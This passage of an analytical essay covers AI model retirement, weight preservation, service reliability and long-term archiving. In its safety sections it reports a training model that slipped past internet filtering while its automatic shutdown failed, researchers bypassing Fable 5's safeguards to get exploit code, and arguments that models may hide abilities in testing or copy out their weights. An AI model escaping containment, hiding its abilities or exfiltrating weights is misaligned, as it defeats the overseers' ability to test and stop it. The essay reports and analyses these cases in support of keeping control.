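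The promise does not include access to retired models. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it, but said it was not committing to do the same for every model.

Anthropic restates the promise with two changes in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. The first change weakens the promise slightly by allowing an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete a model. The second says Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even after the company ceases to exist. This is an improvement, because a promise limited to the company's lifetime would end if it went bankrupt, but a promise to "try" commits Anthropic to very little.

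No other large developer seems to have made a comparable public promise. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon do not mention storing weights in their retirement terms, and Kim reports such a commitment only for Anthropic. The others may still keep their old models. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so it must have kept the weights for those models. But it has not promised to keep them, so nobody can rely on them being available in 2045.

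### How long models have stayed in service

The next table shows how long each model lasted, counted from the date in its snapshot name to the date its developer withdrew it, or has said it will withdraw it, from its own API. The snapshot date can be days or weeks before the public release, so some figures are slightly too high. For comparison, thirty years is 10,957 days.

| Snapshot | Start | Withdrawal from API | Days in service | Days of notice | Share of 30 years |
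|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (second snapshot) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 | 184 | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 676 | 189 | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 774 | 60 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o (first snapshot) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 893 | 184 | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (first snapshot) | 20 June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 495 | 76 | 4.5% |
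| GPT-4o (last snapshot) | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 785 | 92 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 640 | 92 | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 397 | 62 | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 | 183 | 4.5% |

The median model lifespan is 658 days, or 6% of thirty years. At that rate, someone who switched to a newly released model each time theirs was retired would use about 17 models over thirty years. Even if every model lasted as long as GPT-4, they would need nine.

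Newer models seem to have shorter lives, but a table of retired models exaggerates this because the only recent models it can include are those that were retired quickly. Anthropic's record is a fairer test, because the company has retired every Claude model with a snapshot date before September 2025. The median life fell from 502 days for the six models from 2024 to 381 days for the four from the first eight months of 2025. The decline may have stopped, since Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are due to reach 427 and 447 days.

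GPT-4o's retirement dates varied widely across platforms. It left ChatGPT's ordinary chats on 13 February 2026, but OpenAI let business and education customers keep using it in Custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Microsoft retired the first two GPT-4o snapshots from its standard service on 31 March. Requests to those snapshots then went to GPT-5.1 unless customers had turned off automatic upgrades. OpenAI kept the first snapshot in its own API until October and scheduled the second to retire in January 2027. In May 2026, Microsoft was still planning to run customers' fine-tuned versions of the second snapshot until 1 October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI's date.

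### OpenAI's six-month promise and the end of GPT-4o

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from its API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, but OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the difference within a week. OpenAI may still have kept its promise if it gave notice earlier, if a shorter period applied to these models, or if it was using its exception for safety and compliance.

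There is no sign of earlier notice. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT, it said the API was not changing at that time. The API shutdowns it announced in April included the first GPT-4o snapshot and GPT-4.1 nano, but none of the five snapshots in the October notice. Those five were also missing from the list of upcoming shutdowns that summer. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the April announcement, a user listed both later GPT-4o snapshots among the models that would remain. OpenAI now gives 14 October as the date of notice.

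The shorter periods don't seem to apply either. None of the five is a preview. OpenAI's examples of specialised variants are models for chat, programming and in-depth research, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general models. The two "mini" versions don't seem to count as specialised variants either, since OpenAI gave GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 nano six months.

The exception could still apply if OpenAI had a safety or compliance reason, but it has not publicly claimed one. In April it said it was retiring old models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose between models. Digital Matters points out that the October entry gives no reason. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the shutdown, but this is weak evidence because the June notice for GPT-5 is missing too. It would also be strange for OpenAI to leave the models running for another three months if they had a serious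 safety problem. A legal deadline in January would fit the dates better, but nobody has pointed to one.

On the public record, OpenAI broke its promise for these five snapshots. It usually gives the promised notice or comes within a day or so of it. It gave 184 days' notice in April, 183 for GPT-5 and o3 in June, and 182 for GPT-5.1 on 1 October, two weeks before the short notice for these five.

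The missing three months of notice matter most to customers who fine-tuned one of these models. Their versions stop working on the same day as the originals, and they can't train replacements on OpenAI's service after its cutoff in December. Other customers have to switch to GPT-6 Luna, and the last weeks of their notice period fall over Christmas and New Year. Digital Matters warns that Luna costs less per token but reasons before answering by default, which can slow replies, raise the total cost and break older plugins. OpenAI's terms offer customers no remedy if it gives less notice than it promised.

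### What customers do with their notice

Notice is useful only if customers act on it, and Kim's *When the Model Retires* suggests that many do not. Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved code changes) whose descriptions named a retired model or service and used words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026.

A program then matched commits to 46 retirements listed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It kept a commit only if its description named the retired model and used a verb such as "replace" or "remove". It discarded commits by dependency-updating bots, commits made more than 30 days before the announcement, and commits that moved a project to the retired model. Of the 5,139 that remained, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

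Two graduate researchers labelled a sample of 300 matched commits without seeing each other's labels or the program's. They agreed closely on five of six questions, with Cohen's kappa between 0.89 and 0.95. They judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. Many of the others only updated a list of models or some documentation.

Before correction, 72% of commits came after the shutdown date. Kim corrected this figure because false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it. For illustration, if 70% of the late commits and 40% of the early ones were genuine, then out of 100 commits, 72 × 0.7 = 50.4 genuine ones would be late and 28 × 0.4 = 11.2 would be early, so 82% of genuine commits would be late. Kim's correction, which uses separate rates for each provider, also gives 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

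In Kim's study, the researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying. If those shares hold generally, about a third of all migrations (0.82 × 0.40) clearly repaired something that had broken. Kim's abstract goes further than this evidence when it describes the late migrations as happening after the application had started failing.

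Those repairs could take months. Only 27% of late migrations came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. Some owners may not have noticed the failure because their software hid the error. For example, one app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything.

The study probably misses many of the worst cases. It could not count projects whose owners never fixed them, or whose commit descriptions did not name the old model. It also covers only code on GitHub, and companies with paid support staff may do better.

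Late migration was most common among Anthropic's customers, at 89%, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic's notices were also the shortest that Kim could measure. For retirements with 60 to 62 days' notice, 79% to 97% of migrations were late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for the Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, about 14% were late.

Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression that relates the odds of a late migration to the logarithm of the notice period. The coefficient was −1.36 after correction for false matches, so doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^−1.36, or 0.39. If 90% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, the odds are 9 to 1. Tripling the notice to 180 days lowers the odds to 9 × 3^−1.36, or about 2 to 1, so 67% are still late.

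Longer notice plausibly helps, but these figures do not prove it. The regression uses thousands of commits, but all commits about the same retirement share one notice period, so there are only about a dozen separate cases. Across 13 retirements, Kim found a rank correlation of −0.53 between notice and late migration (p = 0.06). For the 12 that the paper lists individually with a known notice period, the correlation is −0.47. Without the Assistants API it shrinks to −0.31, which could easily be chance.

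The Assistants API is also an unusual case to rely on so heavily. Leaving it meant rewriting code rather than changing a model's name, which Kim acknowledges may have encouraged people to plan ahead. Among four OpenAI retirements with 179 to 183 days' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%, so something other than notice must matter a great deal.

The providers' customers may also differ. Of the 12 listed retirements, all those with less than 115 days' notice were Anthropic's and all those with more were OpenAI's, so the data can't separate the effect of short notice from other differences between the two companies' customers. Among Anthropic's retirements, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the longest notice, at 114 days, and the highest late share of all, at 98%.

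Some of the delay comes from customers' own habits. In 94% of migrations the programmer had to edit source code, usually because the model's name was written directly into it. The 85 projects that went through more than one retirement were late 73% of the time, both at the first and at later ones. Some customers learned of a retirement only from an error message, and Kim notes that a provider's warning e-mail may go to a contractor who set up the account. Providers have little commercial reason to be more generous, because only 8% of migrations whose destination was known went to a different provider.

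OpenAI's winter retirements will allow a better comparison. GPT-5 is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026 after 183 days' notice, and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 after 92 days' notice. Both models have the same developer and their retirement dates are five weeks apart, so if short notice causes late migration, a larger share of GPT-4o's customers should move late. The comparison will still be imperfect, because software that calls GPT-4o is generally older and its owners may have stopped maintaining it.

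## Why uninterrupted operation cannot be promised

Notice periods and retirement floors deal with shutdowns that a developer plans. A model can also stop unexpectedly because equipment or software fails, a government or business partner cuts off the service, or the developer finds that the model is dangerous and has to switch it off at once. Better engineering reduces breakdowns but does little about outside orders. Even if a developer could guarantee uninterrupted operation, the promise would be a bad one because it would take away the developer's freedom to stop the model.

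### Breakdowns

Engineers measure reliability as availability, the share of time a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.9% availability allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year.

| Availability | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 days | 110 days |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 11 days |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 26 hours |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes | 2.6 hours |

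A chatbot is usually less reliable than its parts. Suppose one needs its login system, user memory, safety filter, accelerators and search tool, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all five work at once about 99.5% of the time (0.999^5), leaving about 44 hours of downtime a year.

Spare capacity helps if the spares fail at different times. If two data centres fail independently, each works 99% of the time, and either can carry the whole load, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But if faulty software updates take both down together for nine hours a year, availability falls from 99.99% to about 99.9%, and a third data centre running the same software would barely improve it.

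The uptime figure also depends on what counts as downtime and the period over which it is measured. IsDown's *ChatGPT Agent elevated error rate* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI notice that users of its task-performing agent had more errors than usual for about an hour on 9 September 2025. If that hour counts in full, it exceeds the 43 minutes of downtime that a 99.9% target allows over a 30-day month, but it uses only 11% of the allowance over a year. If some requests still succeeded, the provider could reasonably count less than an hour. During Anthropic's misrouting fault of August 2025, users still got answers, so a measure of uptime alone would not have shown the problem.

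A promise of no interruptions is much harder to keep than any target in the table. Suppose Heron is reliable enough to average only one outage, of any length, every ten years. If outages occur at random, the chance of thirty years without one is e^−3, or about 5%.

### Outside decisions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few cybersecurity partners. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

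Users had almost no warning. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply at 9:57 that evening, Eastern time, and an error at 9:59. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison quotes, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. The suspension lasted between 18 and 19 days, about as much downtime as 99.9% availability allows over fifty years.

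The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

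Fable 5 was slightly different when Anthropic restored access to it. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless programming requests than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 handles the requests it blocks. A user whose ordinary debugging request triggers the classifier therefore gets an answer from a different model.

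Anthropic's retirement terms offered no protection against this suspension because they cover only retirements. The company could have kept serving US nationals if it had been able to identify them, but other users would still have lost the model. Courts and regulators could also impose orders that last much longer, and if they ordered a model deleted, a later change of policy could not restore it.

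A commercial dispute can cut off one group of users from a model while others keep access. In August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

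The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections governing how the tool, now called Grok Build, can use OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not explained the reversal.

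Cursor's users still spent about three months not knowing whether they would keep the models. OpenAI had given 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed. It promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but that promise didn't apply because OpenAI wasn't retiring the models. People who use a model through another company's product depend on a contract between the two companies that they may never have seen.

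Developers also depend on suppliers, some of which are their competitors. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, although SpaceX sells the rival chatbot Grok. A shortage of capacity can also limit who gets access. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI temporarily closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers in September 2026 because heavy use of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was straining its computing capacity. This protected existing subscribers by turning away new ones, a choice that would have been harder for a developer that had promised old models to everybody.

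### The freedom to stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

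OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. The pause seems to have affected mainly OpenAI's own researchers, though the headline of IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) might have worried customers, especially as the article also mentioned tool-based use. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October. None of these three news reports mentions customers losing service.

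The pause is still relevant to customers because a similar fault in a released model could require the same response. Another pause may also be needed. KSL reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system three weeks after the restart. OpenAI plans to start a new training run instead of resuming the one that escaped, so that version will not return.

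A good safety rule will sometimes stop a model unnecessarily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false. In August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI extended this rule to all use of that model with tools. Suppose Heron's developer adopts a similar rule, and three false alarms a year each stop heron-2 for three hours. Those nine hours alone exceed the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a year. If the developer owed customers money for missing the target, its staff would have a reason to dismiss the next alert. An availability target should therefore not count safety stops as failures.

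Designing a service to keep running can also make it harder to stop. A service with ten separate sites keeps running until all ten stop. If a stop command works at each site 99% of the time, independently of the others, it works at all ten only about 90% of the time (0.99^10). A developer that adds sites to prevent outages therefore has to test its shutdown system more thoroughly.

### Destroying a dangerous model

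The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that a developer may have to destroy a model's weights after switching it off. He was responding to Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of its released models. He accepts much of the case for the promise, agreeing that old models are useful for research, that users want them, and that some precaution about AI welfare is justified. But he rejects keeping weights to prevent models facing retirement from becoming dangerous. He says that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its AI, it should not have deployed that AI.

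Häggström's main objection starts from the weakness of safety tests. A capable model might deliberately hide its abilities during testing, and people have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. Häggström imagines that Anthropic learns, some time after releasing a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. Anthropic must then be able to shut it down quickly. If the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights may also be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. Häggström argues that Anthropic should then break its promise to keep the weights, and that it should never have made the promise because this situation is plausible.

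The last step holds only if the promise is unconditional. If a developer releases 50 models and has to destroy one, a promise with a narrow exception for extreme danger still protects the other 49. Anthropic's original promise had no exception. Anthropic's constitution has one for extreme cases, but the example it gives is a legal requirement rather than a dangerous ability. The exception has to be narrow because otherwise a developer could save money by calling any old model unsafe and deleting it.

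Weights can also be protected from theft without destroying them. A reader commenting on Häggström's essay proposes keeping them offline in a maximum-security facility, where researchers could find out why the model became dangerous, and permanently deleting them on a fixed date. Keeping the weights offline would make it much harder for an outsider or an AI to copy them, though a corrupt employee might still manage it. Häggström's objection still partly applies, because a company that has publicly promised to keep every model might delay a deletion it ought to carry out.

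The Fable 5 case supports suspending a model first and deciding about deletion later. The government acted on a report about a model that had been public for three days. Deletion would have destroyed Fable 5 over a demonstration that, if Anthropic's later tests are right, the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 could also write. The suspension ended in less than three weeks. A developer can withdraw a model from users within the hour and take longer to decide whether to delete the weights, provided it can keep them secure in the meantime. Deletion also achieves little once outsiders have copies, so it is a poor remedy for an open-weight model.

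### The odds over thirty years

If the chance that a system ends permanently is h in every year, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. At 3% a year, the chance of surviving thirty years is 0.97^30, or about 40%.

| Yearly chance of an ending | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 97% | 90% | 84% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 22% |
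| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |

A developer that wants to be 90% sure of keeping a thirty-year promise therefore needs a yearly risk of service ending of about 0.35%, or an average of one ending every 285 years. The ten snapshots in the previous section had a median service life of 658 days. If retirements came at random with that median, the yearly chance of retirement would be 32%, far above that level, and about one model in 100,000 would still be in service after thirty years. But developers schedule retirements and could choose to schedule them much later.

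A total yearly risk of 3% can come from several risks that don't look alarming. Suppose heron-2 faces a 1% yearly chance of ending because its developer fails with nobody to take over, 1% because of a legal order, and 1% because engineers can no longer make it run on current hardware. If these risks are independent, its chance of lasting thirty years is (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99)^30, or 40%. Adding a 2% yearly chance that management loses interest lowers the figure to 22%.

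Nobody has measured h for an AI model, and it probably changes over time, because old code gets harder to run and the people who wrote it leave. If h is 1% a year in the first decade, 3% in the second and 6% in the third, heron-2 has a 90% chance of surviving ten years but only a 36% chance of surviving thirty. A successful first decade would therefore be weak evidence that the promise will last. If a constant 1% and a constant 5% are equally likely, the chance of surviving thirty years is the average of 74% and 21%, or 48%. Averaging the rates first would give 40%, which is too low.

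Backups make continued operation much more likely if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two organisations can each run heron-2, and each has a 3% chance of dropping out in any year. If one drops out, the other finds a new partner by the end of the year. When the risks are independent, both drop out in the same year with probability 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. The chance that heron-2 survives thirty years rises from 40% with one organisation to 97% with two.

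If one percentage point of each organisation's 3% comes from events that stop both, such as a ban that applies to each of them, the yearly chance of losing both is about 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 1.04%, and thirty-year survival falls to 73%. Adding more partners exposed to the same events could not raise it above 0.99^30, or 74%. In the Fable 5 suspension, one decision reached every outlet, and users lost the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as on Anthropic's own. The extra outlets might have helped if Anthropic's servers had failed, but they could not protect against an order that covered the model itself.

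For a service with no backup, risks that tend to occur together are slightly less harmful than independent ones. If the developer goes bankrupt in the same year that a court orders the model's deletion, heron-2 is lost only once, whereas the same events in different years would create two chances of losing it.

### Why recovery is easier to promise

A promise of recovery allows for stops, so preparation can greatly improve the odds of keeping it. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a stop that would be permanent without preparation. Unprepared, heron-2 has a 40% chance of surviving thirty years. If preparation makes recovery work nine times in ten, the yearly chance of a permanent ending drops to 0.3%, and thirty-year survival rises to 91%. Even if recovery works only half the time, survival is 64%.

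The developer has much more influence over whether recovery works than over governments or earthquakes. It can keep copies in several places, record how to run them and practise restoring them. Any estimate of the chance of recovery, such as nine in ten, is a guess until the developer has run a restoration test, which is the best evidence for it.

The time limit on a promise to restore a model has to fit the likely causes of an interruption. The export order would not have broken a promise to restore Fable 5 within 30 days of any interruption, but it would have broken a seven-day promise, however good Anthropic's engineers were. A three-year order would have broken both, although preserved weights could still make a later return possible. A limit of months or years also lets a developer pause a model for safety reasons without breaking its promise.

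Restoring a model helps less when its users cannot wait. If heron-2 answers calls at a medical advice line, restoring it three weeks after it goes offline does not help people who call in the meantime. The operator needs a second model, preferably from another developer, that it has already tested and can switch to within minutes.

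## Storing a model and keeping it able to run on new hardware

To restore heron-2 after a long interruption, engineers need a complete set of files and a machine that can run them. Archivists have long known how to keep files intact, and a few terabytes cost little to store. Keeping the files runnable is harder, because chip makers and software projects stop supporting old products after roughly ten years, and someone then has to adapt the model's code.

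### What to put in the archive

The developer should build the archive while heron-2 is still in service, since only a working model can produce the recorded outputs that later engineers will need for comparison.

| Part | What to keep | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every parameter, in the number format that the service used | The more precise originals, if the service ran a compressed version |
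| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | The special tokens that mark where a message starts and ends |
| Architecture description | A formula for every calculation, in order | Small constants and tie-breaking rules |
| Inference code | Source code and compiled programs | Default settings for picking tokens |
| Software environment | Installers for the exact versions of the libraries, compiler and operating system | The chip's driver, which software containers normally leave out |
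| Prompts and filters | The system prompt, the conversation template and the filters | The filters' own weights, and any text that software inserts automatically |
| Tools | A description of each tool's interface | Recorded replies, because a live search in 2045 would return different results |
| Test set | Inputs, outputs and token probabilities | Results from inside the model, layer by layer, for a few inputs |
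| Licences | Permission to run, copy and modify every part | Permission for a later custodian to do the same |
| Decryption keys | The keys and instructions for using them | A separate place to keep them |

Under the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), an international standard for archives, an archive should name its future users and keep whatever information they will need to understand the files. An engineer in 2045 may never have seen PyTorch, a software library that many developers use to build and run models, so Heron-2's archive should describe each calculation in ordinary mathematics as well as in code.

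Text inserted automatically into a prompt can spoil a later comparison of outputs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the outputs of the same models on different chips. The conversation template for one of them, Llama 3.2, puts the current date into the system prompt. When a set of tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone altered the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts. Anyone testing heron-2 in 2045 would have to use the date when the developer recorded the original outputs.

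The token probabilities take up the most space after the weights. If the test set has 1,024 texts of 500 tokens, the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and each probability takes 4 bytes, the full record takes about 410 GB. Keeping only the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely tokens at each step, with their token IDs, cuts this to about 4 GB. This makes the measure of fidelity slightly approximate, because the record no longer shows how the remaining probability was divided among the other tokens.

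A developer also has to decide whether to archive the intermediate snapshots from training. The essay on vale.rocks raises the concern that developers have little inclination to preserve each snapshot, and often don't keep even the final model. Users don't need the snapshots, but researchers who study how a model acquired an ability would want some. Ten snapshots would take ten times as much space as the final weights.

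### Copies, checksums and keys

If heron-2 has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes, its weights fill 2 TB. Large cloud companies charge roughly $23 a month per terabyte for storage that customers can read immediately, and about $1 for archive storage that takes hours to retrieve. Keeping one copy in immediate storage and two in archive storage would cost 2 × 12 × (23 + 1 + 1) = $600 a year. Keeping all three in immediate storage would cost $1,656. Paying an engineer to look after the copies for one week a year would cost more than either option.

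The National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), a group made up largely of American libraries and archives, publishes a checklist for preserving digital files. Its *Levels of Digital Preservation v2.0* (2019) starts with two complete copies in separate locations. At the highest level, an archive has at least three copies in places with different disaster threats, so that one earthquake or flood can't damage them all. An archive should also keep a copy on a second type of storage medium, limit who can delete files and log what those people do. A March 2026 revision focused on environmental sustainability, according to NDSA's web page for the checklist.

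The developer has little reason to aim below the top level for 2 TB. It could keep one copy in its own data centre, one with a cloud company on another continent and one on tape at a national library.

Copies are much less useful if nobody checks them. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the checksum. The custodian records heron-2's checksums when the archive is new, stores them apart from the files, and recalculates them at fixed intervals. If a copy no longer matches, the custodian replaces it with a new copy of one that does. The LOCKSS Program, which helps libraries preserve digital material, points out that extra copies also make it more likely that a majority with matching checksums will survive to repair the rest.

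Suppose each of the three copies of heron-2 has a 2% chance of becoming unreadable in any year, independently of the others. If nobody checks them for thirty years, each copy has a 45% chance of becoming unreadable, and the chance of losing all three is 0.45³, or about 9%. If the custodian checks and repairs them every year, heron-2 is lost only if all three fail in the same year, which has a chance of 0.02³ a year, or about 0.02% over thirty years.

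Failures that reach every copy at once are therefore the main danger. A 0.1% yearly chance of such a failure adds up to 3% over thirty years, more than a hundred times the risk from separate faults. An administrator might have permission to delete all three copies, or one unpaid bill might close every account. A fourth copy would help only if it depended on different staff, software and funding. The Orbis Cascade Alliance's *Storage & Geographic Location* guide adds that even perfect storage fails if staff don't know how to recover the files.

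The custodian must also replace the storage media. Hard drives wear out within several years of use. Tapes can last for decades, but new tape drives often can't read tapes from more than a generation or two earlier, so a tape may outlast the machines that can read it. Copying can introduce errors, and NDSA tells archives to verify the files every time they copy them.

Encryption protects stored weights from thieves, but losing the key makes every copy useless. The developer can split the key mathematically into five shares so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. If each share-holder has a 10% chance of losing a share before the next check, the chance that three or more lose theirs is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key-holder. The archive needs one set of checksums for the encrypted files, so that a custodian without the key can check them, and another for the decrypted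 weights.

Every additional copy gives thieves another target. If each site has a 0.5% yearly chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft in thirty years is 14% for one site, 36% for three and 59% for six. These figures assume that a stolen copy is usable. If the files are encrypted and a thief obtains enough key shares in only one theft out of twenty, the risk with three sites falls to about 2%. Three encrypted copies with the key shares held elsewhere are therefore better than one unencrypted copy in a vault. Going from three copies to six would double the exposure to theft and barely reduce the risk of loss.

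Splitting the key also makes it easier to destroy a model that turns out to be extremely dangerous. If the holders destroy three of the five shares, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including any that thieves already have. This works only if nobody has kept a decrypted copy or the complete key. Storing an open-weight model adds no risk of theft, since anyone can already download the weights.

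### How chips lose support

Programmers write programs for NVIDIA's accelerators with its CUDA software. They need CUDA's compiler and libraries to build a program and NVIDIA's driver to run it. These can lose support at different times. NVIDIA released the V100, a data-centre chip, in 2017, according to the independent table *CUDA Toolkit vs Compute Capability Support*. The chip has been losing support in stages.

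| Date | What the V100 loses | Years since release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Support in new versions of CUDA's compiler and libraries | 8 |
| September 2026 | Ready-made test builds of PyTorch; version 2.14 is the last full release | 9 |
| Mid-2028 | NVIDIA's support for the last driver that works with it | 11 |

NVIDIA took the first step with CUDA 13.0, whose compiler can no longer build programs for the V100's generation or the two before it, according to the *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025). NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that programs built with older versions will keep running on any chip the driver supports, and gives the 2028 date for the driver. A V100 can still run old software after that, but without security updates, so a custodian would be wise to disconnect it from the internet.

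When one software component drops support for a chip, everything that depends on that component can lose support too. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* says the project removed support for the V100's generation of chips from one set of builds so it could update cuDNN, an NVIDIA library whose newer versions had already dropped them. The project kept an older set of builds for these chips, as *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* (2026) confirmed in the spring. By September, PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) had announced the end of those builds too. Owners of these chips can stay on PyTorch 2.14 or compile later versions themselves.

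CUDA 13.0 also dropped support for the Ubuntu 20.04 operating system and Microsoft's 2017 compiler, and NVIDIA guarantees compatibility between compiled programs and its libraries only within one major version. An archive that contains heron-2's source code but not the tools to build it could become unusable even while the chips still work.

If NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, follows the V100's schedule, new compilers will drop it in 2030 and driver support will end in 2033. This is an extrapolation, and NVIDIA supported the data-centre chips it released in 2016, the generation before the V100, for a year longer. At eight years per generation, heron-2 would need new code about three times in thirty years.

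Number formats change as well. Many current models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but only two or three significant digits. If future chips don't support it, engineers can convert every weight to a 32-bit number without loss, though this doubles the memory needed. Reproducing the original rounding is harder, because a new chip will round the results of calculations differently from the old one at each step.

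NVIDIA's support dates show when software stops working with a chip, which may be long before the chip fails. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty accelerators and their memory had interrupted its training of Llama 3 about 220 times in 54 days. It was using 16,384 chips, so about 9% of them would have a fault each year if each fault involved a different chip. Some of the faulty chips may have needed only a restart, and all the chips were running under heavy load around the clock. An archive machine that runs for two weeks a year should have fewer faults, but nobody has run chips like these that way for thirty years.

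### Four ways to keep a model running

A custodian can keep the old machines, port the code to new ones, write software that emulates the old chips, or write a simple version of the model that doesn't depend on any particular chip. These methods can be compared by their cost and by how they fail.

Old machines reproduce heron-2 most faithfully while they last. The weights would fill 15 accelerators with 141 GB of memory each, so a working set needs about 16 to leave room for calculations. If 2% of the chips fail permanently each year, 55% are left after thirty years, so the custodian has to start with about 30 to expect 16 at the end. If 9% fail each year, only 6% are left, and the custodian has to start with about 270. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, the initial stock would cost between $0.9 million and $8.1 million. The custodian could pay much less by buying second-hand chips when data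 centres replace them. However, it would also need spare power supplies and network equipment, and there may be no working engineers left who can repair the machine when it fails.

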